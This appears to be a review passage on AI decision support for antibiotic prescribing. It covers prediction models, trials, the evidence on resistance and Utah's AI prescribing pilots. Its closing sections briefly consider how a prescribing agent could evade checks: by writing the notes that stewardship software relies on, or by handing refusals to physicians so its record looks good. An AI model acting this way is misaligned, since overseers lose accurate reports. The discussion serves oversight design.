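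Laboratories usually test a germ against several drugs, including ones the patient never received. Researchers can therefore run a model on old records and check whether the drug it recommends for each patient would have worked against the germ.

In 2019, Yelin and colleagues developed algorithms to recommend antibiotics for urinary infections, using ten years of data on 711,099 infections in 315,047 patients. According to the review *Antimicrobial resistance crisis*, the algorithms cut the share of treatments that did not match the germ from over 8% to below 6% in a one-year test on past records. This result alone does not show that the algorithms chose narrower drugs, because choosing broader ones can also reduce mismatches.

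Kanjilal and colleagues (2020) designed their algorithm to support stewardship, using records of women with uncomplicated urinary infections at two Boston hospitals. Boominathan's study, by members of the same team, also examined urinary infections and found prescribing policies that treated patients more effectively than the clinicians had, with less use of broad-spectrum drugs.

*Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* (Corbin, Sung and colleagues, 2022) used the same Boston records and 8,342 infections from two emergency departments in California. An antibiogram is a hospital's table of how often each drug works against each germ. The personalised version estimates how likely each drug is to work for one patient, using previous diagnoses, drugs, cultures and laboratory results.

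The model had to prescribe each antibiotic as often as the doctors had, but could give it to different patients. This prevented it from improving its results by prescribing the broadest drugs to everyone. In California, the model's choices worked against 85.9% of infections, compared with 84.3% for the doctors' choices and 79.2% when the same drugs were reassigned at random. The difference between the model and the doctors could have been due to chance. In Boston, the model had a clearer lead, at 90.4% compared with 88.1%.

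Corbin and colleagues then lowered the limit on how often the model could choose broad-spectrum drugs until it did only as well as the doctors. At that limit, the model could replace 69% of the combined courses of vancomycin and piperacillin-tazobactam in California with piperacillin-tazobactam alone, and 48% of ciprofloxacin prescriptions in Boston with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

Simulations like these assume that doctors accept every recommendation, but most doctors in the INSPIRE trials declined the prompt. An antibiotic that works against the bacteria in the laboratory may also fail to cure the patient. The budget covers a whole group of patients, so a hospital would have to turn it into a rule for individual patients.

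A rule designed to choose narrow drugs can increase broad-spectrum treatment. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation by Kanjilal's group with 29,508 sepsis patients, in which the rule chose the narrowest drug that the model predicted would work. Treatment that was too narrow fell from 9.4% of patients to 7.3%, but broad-spectrum treatment rose from 89.3% to 92.4%. The rule therefore added about three broad treatments for every two inadequate ones it avoided, which most doctors would accept in sepsis.

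### Resistance that returns to the same patient

An antibiotic can work against a patient's current infection and still lead to a resistant one within weeks. *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections* (Stracy, Snitser et al., 2022) presents a rule for choosing antibiotics based on this risk, using data on 140,349 treated urinary infections and 7,365 wound infections from an Israeli health service.

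Even when the bacteria were susceptible to the prescribed antibiotic, 9.2% of urinary infections came back within four weeks. More than 30% of all infections that returned had become resistant to the drug the patient had taken, or roughly 3 in every 100 treated infections.

To find out how infections became resistant, the researchers sequenced bacteria from 510 patients before and after treatment. In 93% of the *E. coli* infections that became resistant, a different strain had replaced the original, rather than the original mutating. Such replacement occurred in 19% of the infections whose resistance had not changed. Patients who had once had an infection resistant to a drug were more likely to relapse with resistance to it, even up to four years later, so the new strain probably came from the patient's own gut in many cases.

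The model used this history to predict the risk of a resistant relapse with each drug. Choosing the drug with the lowest risk would have reduced resistant relapses of urinary infections by an estimated 70%. A version that kept each drug's total use unchanged would have reduced them by 48%, or one to two per 100 treated infections. Simply avoiding drugs that had failed against bacteria from the patient's earlier infections also reduced relapses, but by less. All these comparisons used infections in which the culture had already shown which drugs would work, so they do not measure how well the rule would perform before culture results arrive.

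In TREAT's terms, Stracy and colleagues added to c, the harm to the patient, but left out s, the harm to everyone else. Boominathan's rule includes harm to others, but only as a fixed penalty for any broad drug. It does not estimate how much resistance a drug will cause, so it would penalize ciprofloxacin and meropenem equally if a hospital classed both as broad. A rule based only on the chance of success does not account for future resistance, however accurate its predictions are.

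### ARMD-Predict and the move between hospitals

The largest of these projects is *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 7.5 million test results from four US academic health systems, each recording whether one antibiotic worked against one germ. Its models typically scored 0.77 for urine cultures from hospital patients and 0.70 for blood cultures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The patient's earlier resistant infections were usually the strongest predictor, as in INSPIRE.

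These scores are modest but can still be useful. Of 27,960 ceftriaxone results from hospital patients' urine, 13.5% showed resistance. A hospital with a 10% limit on resistance and no other information would have to give every patient a broader antibiotic. The model classed about half of the results as likely susceptible, and at least 95% of those were susceptible.

A second cut-off flagged cases that might need a broader drug. It flagged 60% of the resistant results but also up to 20% of the susceptible ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. A one in three chance of resistance is still well above the 10% standard for choosing the broader drug.

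The researchers set both cut-offs on the same data they used to test them, which tends to make results look better than they are. Performance also varied by drug and infection. In blood cultures, the model identified only 11% of ceftriaxone-susceptible results as suitable for narrower treatment. For meropenem it cleared 98.9%, but predicting that meropenem will work does little to help a steward avoid using it.

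Models also lose accuracy at other health systems and in later years. One trained only on Stanford's records scored 0.838 for vancomycin in urine samples from Stanford inpatients, but 0.738 at a health system in North Carolina. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, the average score fell by about 0.04.

Resistance rates differ between hospitals too, so the public research version lets users enter a local rate. Suppose a model trained at hospitals where 20% of bacteria resist a drug estimates a patient's risk of resistance at 10%. At a hospital where 40% resist it, the average odds of resistance are 2.67 times as high, so the correction raises the patient's estimate to about 23%. In a test with 40% local resistance, this correction reduced the typical gap between predicted and observed rates from 20 percentage points to 6. It assumes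 that a risk factor such as a previous resistant infection raises the odds of resistance equally at every hospital, and it cannot fix a model that ranks patients' risks poorly.

### Patients without a culture result

ARMD-Predict and the main analysis by Corbin and colleagues both excluded cultures that grew nothing. A doctor choosing the first drug cannot make this exclusion because the culture results are not yet known. Corbin and colleagues began with 42,448 hospital admissions in which the patient had a culture and an injected antibiotic within a day. After they removed patients with other recent cultures and those whose cultures were negative, 8,342 infections remained.

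Some patients with negative cultures have no bacterial infection, so any antibiotic would appear to work, but the best choice is none. Others have an infection that the culture missed. Corbin and colleagues tried to separate the two groups. They counted patients as uninfected if doctors gave them no antibiotics or stopped the drugs within a day, doctors recorded no bacterial infection, and the patients survived the hospital stay, among other conditions.

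To account for patients whose results were unknown, the researchers gave extra weight to similar patients whose results were known. If only one in four patients of a certain type had a known result, each of those would count as four. The method works only if the records capture how patients with missing results differ from the others.

The data also leave out patients who never had a culture. Clinic doctors may send samples mainly when an infection keeps returning or an earlier drug has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is. A model trained on those samples could recommend broader drugs than most patients need.

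These choice rules also have a more basic limit for stewardship. Corbin's had to give every patient one of the available antibiotics, whereas TREAT could recommend giving none.

### Models that learn from doctors' habits

A laboratory can measure whether a drug works against a bacterium, but no test shows the right day to stop treatment. Researchers therefore often train models on the day doctors actually stopped.

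*Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard, 2026) compared models on children's intensive care records from China and Switzerland. Each morning, the models in effect predicted whether doctors would change the child's treatment that day. The four predicted events were a switch from a drip to another route, a change to a narrower antibiotic, the end of treatment, and a course lasting between one and four days.

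The frequency of an event and the quality of the data mattered more than the complexity of the model. Models that tracked each child from day to day were somewhat better at identifying the days when treatment changed, but their probabilities were less reliable. That is a serious drawback if a rule for choosing treatment depends on the difference between 85% and 95%.

If a doctor continued an unnecessary drug, continuing it counts as the correct answer in the training data. Raehse and colleagues acknowledge that their models probably learn local habits, including bad ones, and propose using them to select children for stewards to review. A steward can reject a model's suggestion, but the models may never select a child whose overtreatment looks routine.

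Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, forecast patients' vital signs to help judge when to switch from intravenous to oral treatment. The forecasts indicate whether a patient is likely to remain stable. A model that copied doctors' timing would recommend the switch too late, because about one in five patients in England stay on a drip although they meet the criteria for tablets.

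### Advice on switching to tablets

Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, tested how clinicians respond to computer advice on antibiotics. Forty-two clinicians from 23 UK hospitals each read 12 descriptions of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether to switch them to tablets. For every case, the clinicians saw the patient's data and a national decision aid. The researchers randomised the clinicians into two groups, and for a different set of cases in each group, they added advice from an AI model and a program based on guidelines.

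Clinicians made mostly similar decisions with and without the AI's advice, and took a similar amount of time. Some of its recommendations were wrong, and clinicians often ignored them. Where the advice made a clear difference, it made switching less likely (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50).

HealthManagement's *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* reports that decisions changed most clearly in one case, where both programs recommended continuing intravenous antibiotics. Most clinicians without the advice chose to switch, while most with it did not. The odds of switching were also lower with advice across all 504 decisions.

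Hospitals want more patients to switch from a drip to oral antibiotics on time, but the advice had the most influence when it supported waiting, which is less useful for stewardship. The study counted the advice in that case as correct because the patient's real doctor had also continued the drip. But if many patients stay on drips too long, agreement with the doctor's decision is weak evidence that waiting was right.

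Clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. Just over half opened at least one, and viewing it took about a quarter of their time on that case. They may not have needed an explanation when they already agreed with the advice. Still, a hospital cannot count on doctors using optional explanations to spot a bad recommendation or learn how the software weighs future patients.

Half of the participants denied that the AI had changed their decisions. Some were surely right, because most decisions did not change, but the result also suggests that people can misjudge how much they rely on AI. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), the CAMO-Net research network's account of the study, says the findings challenge concerns about over-reliance. An experiment with 12 written cases is too limited to support that claim. The participants knew they were testing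 an AI system, and no patients were at risk. They had also volunteered through personal contacts and an infection specialists' mailing list, so they may have been better than most prescribers at spotting bad advice.

### Few trials in live care

Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues searched four databases in June 2026 for AI systems that advise on antibiotics for common infections in hospitalised adults. They found ten eligible studies. Doctors had used the system to treat patients in only three, and the review reports no reduction in broad-spectrum use from any of these.

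The largest study tested ePNa, a decision support program for pneumonia, on 6,848 patients at 16 US community hospitals. After its introduction, the odds of death within 30 days fell by 38% and treatment followed guidelines more often. But ePNa's antibiotic advice came from conventional guideline rules, so the study is weak evidence for using machine learning to choose antibiotics.

Of the three trials, only the one at a hospital in Taiwan randomised individual clinicians. Its system used mass spectrometry to predict resistance about a day earlier than the usual test. The trial covered 1,600 infections with *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, a hospital bacterium that resists many drugs. Within 14 days, 11.5% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 15.1% in the other group.

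That mortality benefit would be large for a result that arrives one day sooner, and it may be due to chance. ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024), the trial's public registration, lists doctors' confidence as the main outcome and does not list mortality. Researchers who look at many unplanned outcomes will sometimes find a difference by chance. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues also rated the trial at high risk of bias, mainly because it relied on surveys of clinicians who knew which group they were in.

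The third study compared 252 patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in their blood before and after another Taiwanese hospital introduced its system. Patients with MRSA went home sooner, but the difference in their survival after a year could easily have been due to chance. China Medical University Hospital reports in *Research & Innovation* that its system had been used more than 741,946 times by March 2026, and that mortality fell from 40% to 28% in cases where the first antibiotic had been inappropriate. Heavy use shows that the system fits into daily work, unlike many earlier tools, but the mortality figures need a comparison group.

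The review did not include the INSPIRE trials, which remain much stronger evidence that a program built around predictions can reduce broad-spectrum prescribing.

### Language models as antibiotic advisers

Language models can read a doctor's notes and recommend treatment in ordinary prose, without a separate model for each drug. Developers often connect them to a hospital's guidelines so that they look up the relevant passage before answering. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* describes a chatbot of this kind that gave accurate recommendations but made clinically relevant errors. The researchers judged it not yet safe for routine use.

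*Improving Antimicrobial Prescribing Safety* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) describes Ask Eolas, which adds a red, amber or green risk rating and a confidence score to a language model's advice. Clinicians might notice a colour more readily than an explanation on another page, but the rating helps only if red answers are wrong more often than green ones.

*Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model small enough for a hospital to run itself. It learned from 750 pages of a Beijing hospital's guidance and from worked answers that a larger model had written. On 123 real cases from the hospital, it scored 0.895 out of 1 when it could look up the guidance, while the untrained model scored 0.748 without the guidance. On 100 broader cases from a medical journal, it scored only 0.600,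 and looking up the hospital's guidance lowered the score.

The larger model that generated the training answers also graded the test, so the trained model may have scored higher because its answers resembled the larger model's. The grades covered correctness, reasoning, fidelity to the case, completeness and concision, but did not separately measure whether the recommended drug was broader than necessary. A model that routinely overprescribed could therefore still score well.

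When software predicts and chooses in separate steps, a hospital can see and change how much weight the choice rule gives to narrower drugs. A language model does both in a single answer, and its stated reasons may not show how it weighed one patient's risk against future resistance. Stewards could estimate that trade-off by giving the model many versions of one case that differ only in the stated risk of a resistant germ, and recording the risk at which it switches to a broad drug. Recommending meropenem for a stable patient with a 1% risk would be overprescribing by INSPIRE's standard, even if the drug would have worked.

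## Whether less prescribing harmed patients or slowed resistance

Most of the studies described so far counted prescriptions. Prescribing less is worthwhile only if the treated patients do no worse and either they or later patients benefit. Researchers have measured antibiotic use well, harm to treated patients moderately well, and resistance in the wider population poorly.

### Antibiotic use and deaths

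The largest pooled analysis covers hospital stewardship with or without software. Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* (2017) combined 221 studies published up to January 2015. In 29 randomised trials, stewardship measures raised the share of patients whose treatment followed hospital policy from 43% to 58%. In 14 trials, they shortened treatment from an average of 11 days by 1.95 days. The reviewers rated both results as high-certainty and thought further trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change their conclusions.

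They also compared restriction, which uses rules such as approval requirements to limit what doctors can do, with enablement, which makes good prescribing easier through advice or feedback. INSPIRE's one-click replacement is a form of enablement. Both improved compliance with policy, and restriction worked better when hospitals added enablement. In an earlier edition, described in SUPPORT Summaries (2016), restriction did better than persuasion after one month, but the difference later largely disappeared.

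In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, 11% died with stewardship and 11% without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from one percentage point fewer deaths to no difference, but because these figures are rounded, the upper limit could be an increase of almost half a point, or nearly 5 more deaths per 1,000 patients. The Antibiotic Review Kit trial did not rule out a rise of about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 admissions after a year, and the pooled trials cannot rule out a rise that small either.

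The evidence on the safety of restriction is weaker. One randomised trial and six other studies raised concerns that restrictive rules delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and other doctors. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections*, a later review, still uses the Cochrane estimates and repeats these concerns.

There is less evidence on software alone. *The effectiveness of information technology to improve antimicrobial prescribing in hospitals* (Baysari, Lehnbom and colleagues, 2016), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, reviewed 45 studies. It found that software made appropriate treatment more likely overall, but the better studies could not confirm the gain. It also found little evidence that software affected deaths or length of stay. The studies differed too much to show whether approval software worked better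 than advice software.

Hatton, Quarton and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing*, reviewed 15 studies of software that advises on the first choice of antibiotic. They found high-quality evidence that it reduces broad-spectrum prescribing. But only four of the papers report randomised trials, and these are not fully independent. Two describe the TREAT trial, and the other two describe the INSPIRE trials, which ran together in the same 59 hospitals.

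The pooled odds of death were 24% lower with software (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.01). If 11% of patients would otherwise die, that would mean about 24 fewer deaths per 1,000. Such a large benefit is hard to explain, because the software did not clearly make patients more likely to receive a drug that worked against their infection (odds ratio 1.26, 0.97 to 1.63). Most of the studies were not randomised, so other improvements in care may account for the lower mortality. The result is better evidence against a large increase in deaths than for a benefit. INSPIRE's safety results did not rule out a modest rise in transfers to intensive care.

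### Resistant infections and *C. difficile*

In *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation*, Baur, Gladstone and colleagues (2017) pooled 32 hospital studies from 20 countries. For each study, they took the rate of cases involving resistant bacteria or *C. difficile* after a stewardship program began and divided it by the rate before. One British hospital, for example, had 353 *C. difficile* infections in 271,538 patient-days before it restricted certain antibiotics and 258 in 373,913 afterwards. The rate fell from 1.30 to 0.69 per 1,000 patient-days, a ratio of 0.53.

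The table compares their results with those of the Cochrane review, which gives the median change and the range covering the middle half of the studies.

| | Cochrane: median change (middle half of studies) | Baur and colleagues: pooled change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* infection | −49% (−81% to −19%) | −32% (−47% to −12%) |
| Resistant Gram-negative bacteria | −13% (−35% to +25%) | −51% (−65% to −32%), multidrug-resistant only |
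| Resistant Gram-positive bacteria | −19% (−50% to +23%) | −37% (−55% to −12%), MRSA only |

Baur and colleagues concluded that stewardship significantly reduces resistant infections. The Cochrane reviewers rated their own evidence on all three outcomes as very low certainty. In a quarter of their studies of Gram-negative bacteria, resistance rose by 25% or more. The two reviews counted somewhat different bacteria and accepted different kinds of study. Cochrane excluded simple before-and-after comparisons with no control group, which made up about half of the studies in Baur and colleagues' review.

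Neither review includes much about software. Only one of the 32 studies that Baur and colleagues pooled lists a decision support system, and the hospital in that study also screened patients for resistant germs and isolated those at high risk. Bosetti and colleagues call the shortage of good data on how such software affects resistance a major obstacle to judging it. *Clinical Decision Support Software for Empirical Antibiotic Prescribing in Hospital* (Hatton and colleagues, 2025) included resistance among its stewardship outcomes, but these varied too much to pool.

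The reduction in *C. difficile* infections is the most consistent result. Part of the benefit goes directly to the treated patient, so infections can fall soon after prescribing changes. The choice of drug seems to matter more than the total amount prescribed. In a simulation described in *Comparing intervention strategies for reducing Clostridioides difficile transmission in acute healthcare settings*, restricting high-risk antibiotics prevented more infections than reducing antibiotic use overall.

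Even *C. difficile* rates can be misleading over a short period. *Antimicrobial stewardship implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a US program in which antibiotic use fell during 2018 from 901 to 870 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. The rate of hospital-onset *C. difficile* was 6.3 cases per 10,000 patient-days in the first quarter, then 5.3, 6.0 and 5.1 in the next three. It fell 19% from the first quarter to the fourth, but a study that stopped after the third quarter would have found a fall of only 5%.

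### Why resistance is hard to measure

A hospital controls only some of the antibiotic use that affects its patients' bacteria. Patients arrive with resistant strains from other hospitals, nursing homes and clinics, and de With and colleagues add that heavy antibiotic use in livestock contributes to human infections. If software prevents resistance on one ward, patients who move from there to a comparison ward bring fewer resistant strains with them, and resistant strains from the comparison ward still reach the ward with the software. Resistance on the two wards then differs less, so a trial can miss a real effect.

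Resistance may also outlast the prescribing that caused it. De With and colleagues write that it can be anything from temporary to irreversible, so a one-year study may end before any decline begins. A study that tracks only one type of bacteria can also miss a rise in another. Van Schooneveld reports that when Rahal's hospital restricted cephalosporins, resistant *Klebsiella* fell by 44% but imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* rose by 69%.

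Hospitals often improve infection control at the same time as prescribing, and better hand washing reduces the spread of resistant bacteria regardless of what doctors prescribe. In Baur and colleagues' analysis, resistance fell by 66% where hospitals combined stewardship with a hand-hygiene campaign and by 17% where they did not. The British hospital described above also improved hand hygiene and moved patients with the infection to a dedicated ward, so restriction may explain only part of its success.

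Before-and-after comparisons, used in 82% of the stewardship studies in one review, cannot separate a program's effect from an existing trend. Suppose resistant infections are falling by 10% a year for unrelated reasons, from 100 to 90, 81 and 73. A hospital that introduces software that has no effect after the second year will have 190 infections in the two years before and 154 in the two years after, a ratio of 0.81. Baur and colleagues found the same pooled ratio for stewardship without extra infection control.

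Hospitals are also more likely to start a program when resistance is unusually high. Some of that peak is chance, so resistance tends to fall afterwards even if the program has no effect (regression to the mean).

An interrupted time series handles trends better because it uses many measurements before and after the change to test whether the level or slope departs from the earlier trend. Researchers have often done these analyses badly. In 2006, *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals* excluded 243 studies for weak designs and accepted 66, of which only 16 had reliable data on resistant bacteria or *C. difficile*. Thirteen of the 16 were time series, but only two of those had used suitable statistics, so the reviewers reanalysed the other 11.

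Results also differed by study design, which is another reason for caution. Baur and colleagues found a ratio of 0.66 in before-and-after studies (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.81) but 1.20 in time series (0.97 to 1.50), which would mean that resistance rose. The team calculated every ratio from simple rates before and after, so even the time-series figure does not account for earlier trends, and it comes from only six studies. The contrast weakens confidence in the pooled benefit, but it does not show that the benefit disappears once researchers account for trends, or that stewardship fails.

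### A trial that could detect an effect

A convincing trial would randomise whole regions, each made up of the hospitals, nursing homes and clinics that regularly exchange patients. TREAT and COMPASS randomised wards, but bacteria move easily between wards. INSPIRE randomised hospitals, which is better, but neighbouring hospitals can still share patients.

The number of regions a trial needs depends on how much resistance the software could plausibly prevent. Suppose 10% of *E. coli* samples resist a broad drug used only in hospitals, and cutting its use by a fifth eventually cuts resistance by a fifth, to 8%. If every sample were independent, a trial would need about 3,200 samples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hospitals accounted for only a tenth of the drug's use, the same cut in hospital use would lower resistance to 9.8%, and the trial would need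 about 350,000 samples in each group. The trial should therefore focus on drugs that hospitals use far more than clinics do.

The trial would need still more samples because samples from one region resemble one another. If resistance rates typically differ between regions by about three percentage points, the intra-cluster correlation is 0.01. With 500 samples from each region, the formula used earlier for the Cambodian trial then multiplies the required number by about six, to roughly 19,200 samples, or 39 regions, in each group. Even with unlimited samples from each region, the trial would need about 32 regions in each group. Adjusting for each region's earlier resistance rate could reduce the number of regions needed.

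The trial might need two years of measurements beforehand and three to five years with the software. The TREAT trial lasted six months, and INSPIRE's first two trials measured 15 months of full use. Researchers should test a random sample of patients for resistant bacteria instead of relying only on cultures doctors order, because the software may change how often doctors order them. They would also have to track hand hygiene and screening in both groups, and test for resistance to the drugs doctors might use instead.

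Such a trial would be expensive, and the comparison regions would have to go without the software for years. Introducing it region by region in random order, as the Antibiotic Review Kit trial did with hospitals, would be easier to accept, but the comparison group would shrink and might be gone before resistance began to change. A cheaper first step would be to count resistant infections in the INSPIRE hospitals, whose owner already stores culture results centrally. This could detect a large effect, but finding none after so short a period would be only weak evidence that the software doesn't affect resistance.

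### How much of the shared benefit is measured

Large randomised trials support the claim that some stewardship software reduces the use of broad-spectrum drugs. The claim that this reduction protects a shared good, by leaving later patients with fewer resistant infections, rests mostly on general research into antibiotic use and resistance.

Van Schooneveld cites studies that link greater antimicrobial use to more resistance in countries, communities, hospitals and individual patients. In a survey of 22 institutions, those that restricted carbapenems used less of them and had less carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*. De With and colleagues report that fluoroquinolone prescribing and resistance have both fallen in Germany. Other differences between the institutions, or other changes in Germany, could explain these findings, but both are consistent with antimicrobial use selecting for resistant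 bacteria.

Individual hospitals have had mixed results on resistance. After one intensive care unit introduced software for antibiotic approval and advice, *Pseudomonas* became more susceptible to three drugs, although total antibiotic use had not changed. *The impact of antimicrobial stewardship program designed to shorten antibiotics use* describes a hospital that shortened its default antibiotic durations as part of a wider program. Antibiotic use fell, but the incidence of carbapenem-resistant and vancomycin-resistant bacteria did not change significantly.

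The evidence is therefore much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The size hardly matters for rules that also benefit the treated patient, such as rules against prescribing antibiotics for a cold.

The size of the benefit to other people matters when a rule withholds a drug from a patient. In the example used for TREAT, a patient with a 5% chance of needing the broad-spectrum drug lost an average of 3 days of healthy life by going without it, while other people gained 8. Nobody has measured that gain. If it were really 1 day, the threshold for giving the drug would fall from a 10% chance of needing it to 3%, and this patient would lose three times as many days as everyone else gained.

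## What the record suggests for AI agents that carry a shared-good constraint

The software described so far advises or restricts a clinician, who still writes the prescription. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, could write it alone. Making such an agent spare antibiotics would require building the shared-good constraint into it or imposing the constraint from outside. None of the trials above tested such an agent, so the lessons here are inferences from those trials.

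### What software may prescribe in late 2026

US federal rules depend largely on whether software advises a professional who can check its reasoning. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US drug and device regulator, explains which programs count as medical devices. In one example, a program recommends a specific antibiotic to a clinician based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such a program. INSPIRE's prompt resembles this example.

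The same program would remain under FDA oversight if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also remains under oversight, because the clinician has too little time to check the advice. This category probably includes many sepsis alerts. Software that advises patients directly is also a device.

State and federal laws also limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Utah can temporarily waive its own rules for AI companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows a chatbot to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. None of the 192 eligible drugs is an antibiotic. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*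 lists short-course antibiotics, controlled substances and injections as higher-risk medicines.

About three months into the pilot, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Many doctors still objected. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers an April letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Perrone reports that they wanted the program halted because automatic renewals could miss side effects and drug interactions.

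Another Utah pilot already includes an antibiotic. Since September 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue first prescriptions for non-severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists clindamycin, an antibiotic applied to the skin, among the permitted treatments and states that the app may not order tablets. The pilot is a mild test of stewardship because a skin treatment reaches far fewer non-target bacteria than a tablet does.

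ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, noted that a state cannot waive federal law, and asked whether the app is a device that needed FDA permission. Under the FDA's guidance, it probably is, because it serves patients and analyses images of their faces.

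AI may soon prescribe oral antibiotics. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle mentions strep throat and recurrent urinary infections as conditions for which AI could soon prescribe.

Utah's main safety test would work poorly for antibiotics. Before a pilot like Nolla's can move to lighter review, its software must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops. Suppose physicians give antibiotics to 100 patients, 28 of whom do not need them, in line with the CDC's estimate for outpatient care. Software that correctly withheld the drug from those 28 would agree with the physicians 72% of the time and fail, while software that prescribed for all 100 would agree every time. The reviewing physicians may prescribe better than average, but a test of stewardship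 should compare both the software and the physicians with guidelines.

### The agent's own judgement or an outside gate

TREAT included a penalty for resistance when it calculated each recommendation, whereas approval requirements make prescribers get permission before using certain drugs. Requiring approval reduced the use of restricted drugs at several hospitals, but it also delayed urgent doses and led some doctors to order unrestricted drugs instead.

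The delays matter less for an agent if the gate is software that responds immediately, but a gate that requires a person's approval would still need to release the first urgent dose without waiting. Substitution could get worse, because only some doctors switched to an unlisted drug, while an agent instructed to give each patient the best treatment available might do so every time. A gate for agents should therefore cover every treatment the agent could choose. Nolla's app works this way, because it can choose only from treatments that the company's protocol already allows.

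An agent's own judgement can consider every drug and cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but it is harder to inspect, especially when a language model predicts and chooses in one answer. A hospital could have the model estimate the chance that each drug will work, use a separate rule with a visible weight to choose among them, and require approval for the few drugs whose misuse does most harm. The Korean hospital whose approval software let every request through for eleven years shows that this approval step also needs someone with the authority and time to refuse.

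### Who supplies the facts

Callers to the University of Pennsylvania's approval line often gave wrong information, and doctors in Sydney chose false reasons from a menu. Both problems were smaller where software could take a fact directly from the record or where a false answer gained the doctor nothing.

This lesson applies well to AI agents, but hospitals increasingly use AI to draft clinical notes. If the agent that prescribes a drug also wrote the patient's notes, stewardship software that relies on those notes would be checking the agent's request against its own claims. The software should instead use culture results, vital signs and pharmacy records that the agent cannot edit.

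Patients at home supply many of the facts themselves. Doctronic asks for a photograph of the pill bottle or label and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. Neither check would help with a sore throat. A patient convinced that only an antibiotic will work could learn which symptoms to report. According to the state's update on Doctronic, outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when users tried to manipulate the system. For strep throat, the software could require a positive test result sent by the laboratory or pharmacy before allowing an antibiotic.

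### Who may override

Doctors declined most of INSPIRE's prompts, yet broad-spectrum antibiotic use fell, so a limit can work even when clinicians are free to override it. Some overrides are based on facts the software doesn't have, such as a resistant infection treated at another company's hospital.

This freedom is harder to justify for an agent, because it may have only the information in the record and because a limit it can waive is not firm. Utah gives the power to people instead. The software must hand over a case when information conflicts or the patient may be getting worse, pharmacists can send any renewal to a physician, and patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. The state also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases.

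If an agent refuses an antibiotic and hands the patient over to the company's physician, who then prescribes it, the agent's record will look excellent while antibiotic use stays the same. Hospital restrictions may have had a similar effect, moving some fluoroquinolone prescribing to discharge. Regulators would have to count prescriptions from both the agent and the physician.

They would also have to check that the physicians have time to consider each request. If an agent handled 10,000 requests a day and passed on 5%, physicians would have 500 to review. At two minutes each, the time Austin Health allowed for an approval call, that would take nearly 17 hours. Hurried reviewers may approve requests without considering them properly, which is one possible explanation for South Korea's 90.2% approval rate.

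### Who sets the weight on other people

Somebody has to decide how much weight to give a future patient's health against the present patient's. TREAT's developers set that weight, and an expert panel chose INSPIRE's 10% cut-off. For an AI agent, the developer, the hospital, an insurer, a public body or the patient could set it.

Companies that renew prescriptions and the insurers they sell to have interests of their own. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that when a company that renews prescriptions also sells to insurers, people should ask whether it is mainly optimising patients' well-being or spending on drugs. An insurer could describe a budget limit as protection for future patients. Early programs created the same risk when they combined every cost into one total.

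Utah's procedure for safety benchmarks could be adapted. A company can propose the benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the relevant regulator must approve them, and the state publishes the agreement. If companies had to submit the weight their agents give to future patients in the same way, doctors and patients could dispute it more easily than they can dispute a human prescriber's weight, which nobody writes down. The regulator would still not know which number is right, since nobody has measured the harm to others from one more course of antimicrobials.

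### A simulated ward with a penalty for resistance

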